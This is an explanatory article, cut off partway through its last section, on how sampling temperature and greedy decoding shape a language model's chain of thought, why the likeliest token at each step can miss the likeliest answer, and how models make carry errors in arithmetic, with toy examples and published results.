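# Why a single chain of thought can go wrong at low temperature, even when the model is confident

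## How a model writes a chain of thought, and what temperature changes

A large language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time. Given a problem that takes several steps, it usually writes out its working before the answer. The working and answer together are called a *chain of thought*, or chain for short. *Temperature* is a number that controls how random the choice of each piece is. Chains can contain false steps even at temperature zero. Many people set the temperature at or near zero for mathematics and other problems with one right answer because they believe this brings out the model's best reasoning.

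### Tokens and scores

The pieces are called *tokens*, and each may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's developer help page *Understanding and counting tokens*. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) describes two ways that model families split numbers into tokens. Alibaba's Qwen models and the early versions of Meta's Llama give every digit its own token. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a separate token for each number of one, two or three digits. The number 23 is therefore two tokens for Qwen and one for a recent Llama.

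A model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens or more. It uses the text so far to compute a score, called a *logit*, for every token in it. The *softmax* function then turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1.

At each step, the model outputs this whole list of probabilities. A separate and much simpler routine, the *sampler*, picks one token from it. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares the pick to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, one piece per token. A token with probability 0.45 takes up 45% of the line. Even if that piece is the largest, the dart will land somewhere else 55% of the time. The sampler adds the chosen token to the end of the text, and the model repeats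 the calculation on the longer text.

### What temperature does to the scores

Temperature, written T, enters just before the exponential. The softmax divides every score by it:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1, dividing by T leaves the scores unchanged.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced their method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* with a word problem about a cafeteria. The cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have? Suppose a model has already written "23 − 20 = 3" and then "3 + 6 =", and that only three tokens have any real chance of coming next. The scores below are invented, and they are much closer together than a real model's would be for such an easy sum.

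| Next token | Score | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.2 | T → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.0 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0 |

Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.2 multiplies them by five, so the gap between the top two grows from 0.5 to 2.5. The token "9" is about 1.6 times as likely as "8" at T = 1 and about 12 times as likely at T = 0.2. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens, because all the scores are divided by the same positive number.

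The scores are also the same in every column. Lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.2 makes the model's first choice look nearly certain, but involves no further arithmetic or information about the apples. If the scores of "9" and "8" were swapped, the same change would raise the probability of the wrong digit from 57% to 92%. Lowering the temperature enlarges any lead already in the scores, whether or not the leading token is right.

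As T approaches zero, the leading token's probability approaches 1. Always taking the most probable token is called *greedy decoding*. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software decodes greedily at that setting. A high temperature flattens the distribution and gives unlikely tokens a better chance, so samplers often combine temperature with a cut-off. A common rule called top-p keeps only the most likely tokens that together cover a set share of the probability, say 90%, and drops the rest.

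### Writing the steps down

When Wei and colleagues published their paper in January 2022, people usually prompted a language model with a few example questions and answers, without working, followed by a new question. In the paper's illustration, a model prompted this way is asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more, and it answers 27. Wei and colleagues added the working to the examples, using eight sample problems for most of their arithmetic tests. The model imitated the format, writing that 23 minus 20 leaves 3 apples and that 6 more makes 9.

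On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the performance of the largest GPT-3 model and Google's largest PaLM model, which had 540 billion parameters. It didn't help small models, which wrote fluent but illogical chains. These models have long since been overtaken, but two of the control experiments still help explain why chains work. In one, the model replaced the working with a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. In the other, it wrote the working after the answer. Both did about as well as no working. So extra length alone didn't help, and neither did steps written after the answer, when the model could no longer use them to reach it.

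Once the model has written "23 − 20 = 3", the 3 is part of the text from which it computes every later score, and the model can use it in the second sum. Aboulalaâ calls this a feedback loop, in which the output becomes part of the input. A mistake becomes part of the input in the same way. If the sampler had picked "4" after "23 − 20 =", the 4 would be in the text when the model came to add the 6. The procedure never erases a token. A model can write that the last line was wrong and redo the sum, but the mistake and the correction both stay in the text.

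Models no longer need worked examples in the prompt to write a chain of thought. Developers now train *reasoning models*, often by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to write out long reasoning before they reply. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) splits the output of such a model into a reasoning trace and a final answer, often separated by a special marker. Users may never see the trace. OpenAI, for example, leaves its models' reasoning tokens out of the visible answer but bills for them as output.

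### From the probability of a token to the probability of being right

When people say how "likely" a model's answer is, they can mean any of several quantities, and the values of these may be far apart.

The *next-token probability*, shown in the table above, is the chance that the sampler writes a particular token at a particular point. The *chain probability* is the product of the next-token probabilities of all the tokens in one exact chain. It shrinks quickly with length. A chain of forty tokens, each with probability 0.95, has a chain probability of 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13, and real chains can run to thousands of tokens. A tiny chain probability therefore doesn't mean the chain is bad. Much of the shrinkage comes from wording, because "they used 20" and "20 went into lunch" begin two different chains even when the reasoning is identical.

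The *answer probability* ignores such differences because it is the sum of the probabilities of all the chains that end in a given answer. Arzhantsev and colleagues use this sum and point out that a single sampled output shows only one of those chains, so it is not enough to determine the answer's total probability.

The cafeteria problem shows the difference. Suppose that at T = 1 a toy model starts with "23 − 20 = 3" with probability 0.6 and with "23 + 6 = 29" with probability 0.4. After the first start it has the three options in the table, and after the second it always subtracts 20 correctly, so there are four possible chains.

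| Chain | Chain probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9 | 0.6 × 0.57 = 0.34 | 9 |
| 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 8 | 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 | 8 |
| 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 3 | 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.05 | 3 |
| 23 + 6 = 29, then 29 − 20 = 9 | 0.40 | 9 |

Two different chains lead to the answer 9, so its probability is 0.34 + 0.40 = 0.74, even though no single chain has a probability above 0.40.

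The *solve rate* is the probability that one sampled chain answers the question correctly. It equals the answer probability of the correct answer, here 0.74. Knowing which answer probability to use requires an answer key, because the model's probabilities for 9, 8 and 3 don't show which of them is the actual number of apples.

A real model has too many possible chains for anyone to add up their probabilities. Aboulalaâ calculates that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of a hundred tokens. Researchers instead estimate the solve rate by running the same question many times and counting the correct answers. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025), for example, sampled 1,024 chains per question at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2 and used the share that were correct to approximate the model's probability of being right.

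Chain probability, answer probability and solve rate all depend on the temperature. Lowering the toy model's temperature to T = 0.2 raises its solve rate from 0.74 to about 0.93, because the favourite at each choice happens to lie on a route to 9. Greedy decoding raises it to 1. In general, greedy decoding pushes the solve rate on any one question to 1 or 0, because every run produces the same chain (apart from small hardware effects that can make outputs differ even at temperature zero). Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, saw this in GPT-3.5. On two of their ten exams, one on law-school logic problems and one on SAT mathematics, accuracy on individual questions was all-or-nothing at temperature 0 and more mixed from 0.1 upwards, while the average over all the questions hardly moved.

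### Why people set the temperature to zero

OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend a temperature at or near 0 for some tasks that call for accuracy. In guidance still online in August 2026, OpenAI tells developers that "the temperature of 0 is best" for data extraction and truthful question answering, although it adds that temperature differs from truthfulness. Anthropic recommends a value closer to 0.0 for analytical and multiple-choice tasks on the *Method* page of its Ruby library's reference documentation. Researchers also favored greedy decoding, which is equivalent to temperature 0, for years. Wei and colleagues used it, and two years later *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (Wang and Zhou, 2024) still described it as the predominant choice for reasoning tasks. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) explained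 that such tasks usually have one fixed answer, so variety seemed to have no use.

Repeatability is the strongest reason to use a low temperature. A system that returns the same output for the same input is easier to trust, debug and audit. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Stochastic CHAOS*, though they otherwise argue against deterministic output.

People also lower the temperature to keep out stray tokens. Every token in the vocabulary has some probability of being drawn, including the implausible ones. Aboulalaâ supposes that implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, the chance of drawing at least one of them is then almost 1, and everything after it builds on it. *CarBoN* (2025), a paper on choosing among several sampled answers, cites an earlier finding that sampling at temperature 1.0 sometimes led a model to write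 Chinese characters in the middle of a solution. In the paper's own tests, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, did better on competition mathematics at lower temperatures. Lowering the temperature makes stray tokens much less likely. In the apples example, the token with probability 0.08 at T = 1 drops to about 0.00004 at T = 0.2.

Neither reason is evidence that the reasoning is better. Renze and Guven found that much of the advice on temperature was based on "guesswork, gut instinct" and informal trial and error, so they gave nine models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, multiple-choice exams at temperatures from 0 to 1, with ten attempts at each question. Temperature had no statistically significant effect on accuracy for any of the nine. They still recommended 0 because it makes results reproducible without reducing accuracy. Most of the models took an exam of only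 100 questions, so a difference of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

Newer results look similar. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on 175 programming problems under several samplers. Each sampler scored between 61% and 64% at temperatures up to 1, but top-p sampling fell to 51% at 1.3. On mathematical problems, *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49 correct answers out of 156 at temperature 0, 50 at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 46 at 1.0. The paper presents the moderate settings as the best, although they beat temperature 0 by only one answer.

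There are good reasons to avoid high temperatures, and perhaps to use low ones with very small models, but they don't establish that temperature zero produces a model's best chain. That belief also assumes that favouring the most likely token at every step favours the most likely chain as a whole. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call a precise version of this assumption "a common misconception". Lowering the temperature raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales, one step at a time. They prove that this differs from raising the probabilities of complete chains to the same power and rescaling those.

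## Why taking the likeliest token at each step can miss the likeliest answer

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, but it can still miss the most probable answer for two reasons. The chain it writes may not be the most probable chain, and the most probable chain may not end in the most probable answer. Small examples with invented numbers show how each happens, and since 2024 several groups have looked for the same effects in real models.

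### The most probable chain

Suppose a toy model writes two tokens. It gives the chain "ab" a probability of 0.40 and the chains "ba", "bb" and "bc" 0.20 each. The first token is therefore b with probability 0.60 and a with probability 0.40, so greedy decoding takes b. Whichever token it takes next, the finished chain has a probability of 0.20, half that of "ab".

The next-token probability of b is the sum of the probabilities of every chain that begins with b, and here three less likely continuations add up to more than one likelier one. Greedy decoding picks the token with the largest sum, but it can then follow only one of that token's continuations.

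A low temperature has the same weakness. Write α for 1/T, the power to which temperature T raises each next-token probability, and p(xy) for the probability of the chain that starts with token x and continues with y. The probability of x is the sum of p(xy) over all y, so its weight at low temperature, before rescaling, is

w_temp(x) = (Σ_y p(xy))^α

Karan and Du call the alternative, in which the power applies to complete chains, the *power distribution*. To find the weight of the first token there, add up the chains that start with it:

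w_power(x) = Σ_y p(xy)^α

Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities of a token's possible continuations and then raises the total to the power α, while the power distribution raises each probability to α before adding. At α = 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5, low-temperature sampling gives a the weight 0.40² = 0.16 and b the weight (0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20)² = 0.36. The power distribution also gives a 0.16, but it gives b only 0.20² + 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.12. So b is more likely than a under low-temperature sampling but less likely under the power distribution. The same formulas apply at every later position in a longer chain, with y standing for all the text still to come.

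After rescaling, the complete chains have these probabilities:

| Chain | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Power 2 | Temperature 0.25 | Power 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| ba, bb, bc (each) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Lowering the temperature makes the model's most probable chain rarer, and at temperature zero the model never produces it. Sampling from the power distribution makes that chain more common. Karan and Du give the general rule that the power distribution favours tokens with a few strong continuations, while low temperature favours tokens with many weak ones. The gap between the two methods can be arbitrarily large, even for two-token chains, according to Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*.

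A real model has too many possible chains for anyone to compute the power distribution exactly, so Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a distribution whose total is unknown. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps or rejects the new version based on the ratio of the two versions' probabilities, raised to the power α, with a correction for how likely the program was to propose each one. The unknown total cancels out of this ratio. After ten attempts, the program writes the next block. On competition mathematics, this *power sampling* generates nearly nine times as many tokens as an ordinary run.

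Zhou and colleagues ran a modified version of the method on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, using the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The resulting chains tended to be more probable under the model than chains sampled at low temperature.

### The most probable answer

Suppose a model tries method A on a problem with probability 0.55 and method B with probability 0.45. Method A leads to a wrong answer with probability 0.60, while method B leads to the right answer with probability 0.90.

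| Chain | Chain probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Method A, likelier continuation | 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33 | wrong |
| Method A, other continuation | 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22 | right |
| Method B, likelier continuation | 0.45 × 0.90 = 0.405 | right |
| Method B, other continuation | 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.045 | wrong |

The right answer has a probability of 0.22 + 0.405 = 0.625, so most sampled chains are correct. Greedy decoding picks method A and reaches the wrong answer on every run.

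In this table the most probable single chain is a correct one, at 0.405, so a perfect search for that chain would find the right answer. But this depends on wording. If the model has two equally likely ways to phrase the correct finish of method B, each of those chains has a probability of about 0.20. The most probable chain is then method A with its wrong answer, at 0.33, even though the right answer still has a total probability of 0.625. Finding the likeliest answer requires adding up the probabilities of all the chains that reach each answer. Self-consistency approximates that sum by sampling several chains and returning the most common answer.

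Greedy decoding can also do better than sampling. If we swap "right" and "wrong" in the table, the right answer has a probability of only 0.375, yet greedy decoding finds it every time, while a single sampled chain fails five times out of eight.

On a test made up of these two questions, greedy decoding gets one right. Sampling one chain per question also gets one right on average, since 0.625 and 0.375 add up to 1. A benchmark that mixes both kinds of question can therefore show the same average score at every temperature even though the results on individual questions change, much as Renze and Guven found with GPT-3.5.

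Training gives a reason to expect reverse cases in practice. Developers often fine-tune models on worked solutions using a *cross-entropy* loss, which is lower when the model gives the solution shown a higher probability. Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, point out that this loss doesn't depend on how the rest of the probability is divided. They imagine questions with three possible answers, the first two of them correct. One model gives these answers probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so it's never wrong. A second model gives 5/8 to whichever correct answer the training data showed, 1/8 to the other correct answer and 1/4 to the wrong one. The second model has the lower loss because 5/8 is more than 1/2, although a sample from it is wrong a quarter of the time.

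Greedy decoding from that second model would never be wrong, because its leading choice is always a correct answer. Greedy decoding removes errors like these, where a little probability is spread thinly over wrong choices, but it repeats an error on every run if the error is the leading choice, as with method A. Dhanakshirur and colleagues' remedy is to add a penalty for spread-out probabilities during training, and they report higher accuracy on mathematics and programming problems.

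### Forking tokens

In both toy examples, one early choice settles most of what follows. In a real chain, a token whose choice strongly affects which final answer the chain reaches is called a *forking token*. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find such tokens and tried it on GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since surpassed.

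Bigelow and colleagues first had GPT-3.5 write one chain greedily and recorded the probabilities of the leading tokens at every position. Then, for each token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten per position, they kept the chain before that position, added the token and had GPT-3.5 finish the text 30 times. A second model extracted the final answers. They weighted these answers by GPT-3.5's own probabilities to estimate how likely each answer was at that position. If the estimates stay flat along the chain and then jump, the token at the jump is a fork. The researchers used a statistical model of sudden changes to decide which jumps to count.

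One of their questions, from a dataset called HotpotQA whose questions require several facts, was about an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first part of the chain, the most probable final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34, the greedy chain named Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967. After that, almost every continuation ended in "Mia Sara", so greedy decoding missed the answer that had been most probable at the start. In the next reasoning step, the model credited her with a film she never appeared in. If it had written "Robin" at token 34, the final answers would have been completely different.

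On a physics question, the model went wrong later, when it stated the result. Its chain of thought contained an equation that works out to the correct option, 8.9 m/s². For the first digit, the model gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" 29%. It wrote 9.8 m/s², the familiar figure for gravity at the Earth's surface.

Some forks occur at tokens that look harmless. In a word problem from GSM8K, the chain forked twice, each time at an opening parenthesis that began an unneeded aside such as "(kWh)". At the second fork, the most likely answer was either $3,528 or $504, depending on whether the parenthesis was opened. The correct answer, 21, had been the most likely at the start but disappeared partway through the chain.

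Forks were much more common in some tasks than in others. Bigelow and colleagues found at least one fork in 63% of chains for a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% for MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and 27% for GSM8K, but none for a simple puzzle about tracking a flipped coin. In most chains without a fork, the model favoured one answer from beginning to end. These percentages are rough because the team tested only around 30 questions for most tasks, as the method used about a million tokens per chain.

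Another 2024 method, Wang and Zhou's *CoT-decoding*, starts a separate text from each of the few most likely first tokens and continues each one greedily. When models of the time were not told to reason step by step, the ordinary greedy text often gave only an answer, while one of the alternatives included the working. The method chooses the text whose answer tokens have the largest probability lead over the next most likely tokens. Current models write out their working without such help, so the choice of first token matters less than it did.

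Thirty samples per token leave enough noise to produce what looks like a fork. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) checked how much of the movement was real by drawing 200 samples per candidate token on 100 multiple-choice questions, using 1.77 billion tokens in total. They did this at every token for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at every sentence for a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The curves became smooth almost everywhere, but a few sharp jumps remained. The random variation shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as expected for independent draws. So most of the token-by-token variation in smaller runs comes from sampling, and a typical token barely affects the answer, but the few remaining jumps are real forks.

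The smoothness also makes it possible to estimate with fewer samples. The 2026 estimator finds the jumps, then averages neighbouring positions between them. It helps most when samples are scarce. When the team resampled Llama at every fourth token, the estimator made 5 samples as informative as 25 and 30 samples as informative as about 100, but it added nothing to runs that already had 100. When they resampled at every token, the gain was about 22-fold with 5 samples and 7-fold with 30.

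The smoothed estimate helps least with the largest forks, where it would be most useful. Bigelow and colleagues measured a fork's size by how much probability moves from some answers to others between neighbouring positions. The smoothed estimate beat the raw counts for shifts of at least 0.10, but it had no advantage for shifts of at least 0.15 and did slightly worse on the 21 questions with shifts of at least 0.20. Both models were small, and Llama's continuations stopped at 400 tokens, so nobody yet knows how forks are spread over the far longer chains of current reasoning models.

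### What to do when the model is uncertain

Resampling every position takes far too much compute for everyday use, even with the faster method. The model already computes next-token probabilities for every chain, and a position where they are spread across several tokens might be a fork. Some researchers want the decoder to explore the alternatives at such positions, while others think that sampling there mostly adds mistakes.

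Zhou and colleagues favor exploring. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as probability spreads out, and they look for places where entropy jumps from one token to the next. To test whether these jumps mark forks, they took one chain for each MATH500 problem and chose five positions from the largest tenth of jumps and five from the smallest tenth. They rewrote the rest of the chain 16 times from each position. The number of different final answers averaged 63% of the number of rewrites after the largest jumps and 47% after the smallest.

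Entropy jumps mark forks, but only loosely. Even at the least promising positions, 16 rewrites produced between seven and eight different answers. Zhou and colleagues then changed Karan and Du's revision procedure to cut the chain at entropy jumps more often than elsewhere. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 67.4% to 71.9%, but Phi-4-mini's only from 68.7% to 68.8%.

*Sample Smart, Not Hard* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues against sampling at positions where the model is uncertain. In problems with one right answer, it argues, a flat probability distribution over next tokens usually means that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, and seldom that several continuations are equally good. Its rule, *Greedy-Threshold*, therefore takes the top token whenever that token's probability is below 0.3 and samples as usual otherwise.

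Part of their evidence comes from comparing the model's ranked tokens with the next token of a reference solution. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the top token seldom matched when its probability was low, and lower-ranked tokens matched even less often. At confident positions, the top token matched 91% of the time and the second-ranked token 4%. Li and colleagues also found that chains with more low-probability tokens were less often correct. Neither finding is conclusive, because the first test counts a good rewording as a mismatch, and in the second, hard questions may cause both the uncertainty and the wrong answers.

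Applying the Greedy-Threshold rule is a better test. Li and colleagues ran OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, drawing 32 chains per problem. The rule raised the share of correct chains from 56.1% to 59.9% on the 2025 problems and from 48.7% to 55.2% on the 2024 problems. Each year has only 30 problems, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. On GSM8K, they report only majority votes over several chains. There, the rule raised accuracy by at most 1 point with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and by up to 2.8 points with two smaller Qwen2.5 models.

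These results conflict less than the arguments around them do. Zhou and colleagues' program can reject a rewrite that turns out badly, whereas a single sampled chain must continue from whatever token is drawn. Random sampling at a fork is therefore risky with only one draw, but it can help when there are several draws and some way of choosing between them.

The two methods also act on different positions. The leading token had a probability of 54% in the physics question above, and method A had 55% in the toy example. Greedy-Threshold wouldn't act on either position, because both probabilities are well above 30%. Li and colleagues' experiments fit this reading. Majority voting improved the most when they sampled only at positions where the top token had a probability between 30% and 60%, and didn't improve at all when they sampled only at the least certain positions.

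### One greedy chain against one sampled chain

The toy examples show that greedy decoding can win or lose, so only measurements can show which happens more often. Joshi and colleagues make the most sweeping claims against it. They tested models on GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of arithmetic word problems, and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling raised average accuracy across the three from 67% to 82% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill, from 62% to 73% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and from 64% to 72% for Mixtral-8×7B-Instruct.

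But the sampled score counts a question as solved if any one of 16 chains reaches the right answer. By that standard, someone tossing a coin 16 times would solve almost every yes-or-no question. The comparison can show that a model is able to write correct chains that greedy decoding misses, but not that one sampled chain is better than one greedy chain.

The numbers themselves also have problems. The table's caption labels its values "simulated". A rise from 67% to 82% means that sampling corrected at least 15 of every 33 questions that greedy decoding got wrong, or 45%. Joshi and colleagues give the share as 31%, and the three test sets would have to differ greatly to explain the gap. These figures are weak evidence for any exact claim about how much greedy decoding loses.

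The 2026 study of temperature and prompting strategies makes a fairer comparison because it uses one chain on each side. Greedy decoding got one fewer question right than the moderate temperatures, which is effectively a tie.

Studies of power sampling found much larger differences, in favour of low temperature. Zhou and colleagues, and Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, both used ordinary sampling at temperature 1 and nearly greedy sampling at temperature 0.25 as baselines. The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems solved with one chain per problem.

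| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.25 | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 35.9 | 62.3 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 39.0 | 63.1 | Talwar and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 50.1 | 68.3 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B (base) | 58.5 | 77.3 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 55.5 | 66.4 | Zhou and colleagues |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 42.9 | 45.3 | Zhou and colleagues |
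| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.1 | 75.4 | Talwar and colleagues |

A *base* model has been trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B show the contrast most clearly. In Talwar and colleagues' tests, lowering the temperature raised the base version's score by about 24 points and the instruction-trained version's by only 2. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the instruction-trained version did slightly better at temperature 1, scoring 35.9% against 35.1% at the lower temperature.

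People who use chatbots nearly always use models with this further training. For these models, sampling at moderate temperatures seems to lower accuracy only slightly, which agrees with the flat results that Renze and Guven reported for earlier models. Phi-4-mini, which gained 11 points, is an exception. None of these comparisons shows a clear loss of average accuracy from writing one chain at low temperature. The harm is on particular questions where the greedy chain takes a wrong step, because running it again repeats the mistake even if most sampled chains would have been right.

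### Whether more probable chains are better chains

If greedy decoding misses the model's most probable chains, a method that finds them might reason better. Karan and Du's results with power sampling suggest that it does. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 74.8% of the problems with power sampling, 69.0% at temperature 0.25 and 49.6% at temperature 1. For Phi-3.5-mini, the corresponding figures were 50.8%, 47.8% and 40.0%. Zhou and colleagues' version of power sampling beat low temperature by 0.3 to 10.7 points in all 20 of their comparisons, which covered five models and four benchmarks.

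An infinitely high power would amount to searching for the single most probable chain, but Karan and Du got their best results at a power of 4. They note that maximising probability is not necessarily the best way to reason, as one would expect if the most probable chain can end in the wrong answer.

Talwar and colleagues accept that accuracy rises but dispute the explanation. In October 2026 they reported that existing samplers don't reach the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. At high powers, Karan and Du's procedure accepted a rewrite almost only when it was more probable than the old text, so it got stuck at a local peak in probability. A rival method grows 64 partial chains in parallel and periodically replaces weaker ones with copies of stronger ones. Within 64 tokens, about eight chains held nearly all the weight, and the 64 finished chains had only six distinct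 beginnings among them.

A much cruder procedure did almost as well on mathematics. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 chains at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, this solved 70.0% of MATH500, compared with 70.6% for the 64-chain method. With the instruction-trained version, both scored 76.9%. On GPQA, the crude procedure scored lower than plain low-temperature sampling for all three models. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the gains come from selecting probable chains, whether or not the selection follows the power distribution.

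Zhou and colleagues have some evidence against that conclusion. They compared their own method with simple selection, which generates many chains and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. Using about the same number of tokens, their method scored higher in 11 of 12 comparisons. The two papers tested different samplers and selection rules, so the disagreement is still unresolved.

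To avoid the samplers' faults, Talwar and colleagues trained models to imitate the power distribution directly. This gave their best results with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 78.4% on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, compared with 75.4% and 35.1% at low temperature. Phi-3.5-mini gained about two points on MATH500 and nothing on GPQA.

Training collapsed with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, and the model wrote replies that were much too short. Talwar and colleagues attribute this to the training target, chain probability, which shrinks with length and so favors short chains. If a full solution has a probability of 0.13 and a bare answer has a probability of 0.2, a perfect search for the most probable chain would return the bare answer, with no working.

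## How a model gets an arithmetic step wrong

A chain of thought can go wrong at a single digit. Suppose a model is about to write one digit of a sum, and only the correct digit and one wrong digit have any real chance of coming next. If the correct digit has a probability of 0.55 at T = 1, the sampler still writes the wrong one in 45% of runs. This is a *chance error*, and lowering the temperature toward zero removes it. If the correct digit instead has a probability of 0.45 at T = 1, the wrong digit is more likely, and lowering the temperature toward zero makes the sampler almost certain to write it, which is called a *ranked-first error*.

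| Probability of the correct digit at T = 1 | T = 0.2 | T = 0.1 | T → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0 |

At T = 1 the two cases look much alike, and it would take about 400 runs to tell with reasonable confidence which digit the model gives the highest probability.

Greedy decoding always picks the token the model ranks first, so the first wrong digit in a sum must be one the model ranked above the correct digit. Grover (2025), in *Reliability Under Randomness*, gave three older open models 240 short problems, such as (45 − 12) × 3 + 7, and asked for only the final number. Qwen2.5-3B answered 11.7% correctly with greedy decoding and 12.1% at T = 1. Mixtral-8x7B scored 30.4% and 30.3%. If most of the mistakes at T = 1 had come from sampling a lower-ranked token, greedy decoding would have scored far higher.

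Grover's scoring took the first whole number in each reply, which penalises a model that shows its working first. Mixtral often did that, but Qwen always replied with a bare number, so its 88% failure rate under greedy decoding does reflect wrong numbers. The third model, OLMoE-7B, was a base model and got almost everything wrong. Its accuracy still fell from 5.8% to 3.8% as the temperature rose, so chance errors did make it worse.

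### Writing a digit before working out the carry

People add long numbers from right to left, because each column may pass a carry to the column on its left. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to write the leading digit first. Two sums show the difficulty:

347 + 152 = 499

348 + 152 = 500

The questions differ by one in the units column, yet every digit of the answer changes. In the first sum, the units add up to 9 and there is no carry. In the second, they add up to 10, so a 1 is carried to the tens column, which raises its total from 9 to 10 and causes another carry to the hundreds. A model that writes the answer directly has to work through the units and tens columns before it can choose between 4 and 5 as the first digit.

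The difficulty comes from columns whose digits add up to 9, which produce a carry only if they receive one from the right. Columns that add up to 8 or less never produce a carry, and those that add up to 10 or more always do. With random digits, only one column in ten adds up to 9, and two such columns in a row occur once in a hundred. A model that looks just one or two columns ahead will therefore get most sums right, which may be why training doesn't lead it to learn a better method.

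Models with three-digit tokens write 499 or 500 as a single token, so they have to choose all three digits at once. In longer numbers, the same problem occurs at the boundaries between tokens.

### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google, February 2026) measured how often leading models get addition wrong. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, the team generated 100 problems that each added two random numbers of that length. They sent all 10,000 to each model with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They marked leniently, ignoring commas and accepting a reply if any number in it was the correct answer.

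Every model without a code tool fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits. The models date from 2025 or earlier. The prompt asks for no written steps, so the results don't show how the models would do if they worked column by column. Bie and colleagues report no temperature or other decoding setting and no repeated runs of the same sum, so their data can't separate errors caused by random sampling from errors where the model ranked a wrong token first.

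Most of the wrong answers fit one of two patterns. In a *close-carry error*, the leftmost wrong digit is either one too high when the column to its right adds up to 9, or one too low when that column adds up to 10, including any carry into it. For example, a model makes this error if it starts the answer to 347 + 152 (499) with a 5 or the answer to 348 + 152 (500) with a 4.

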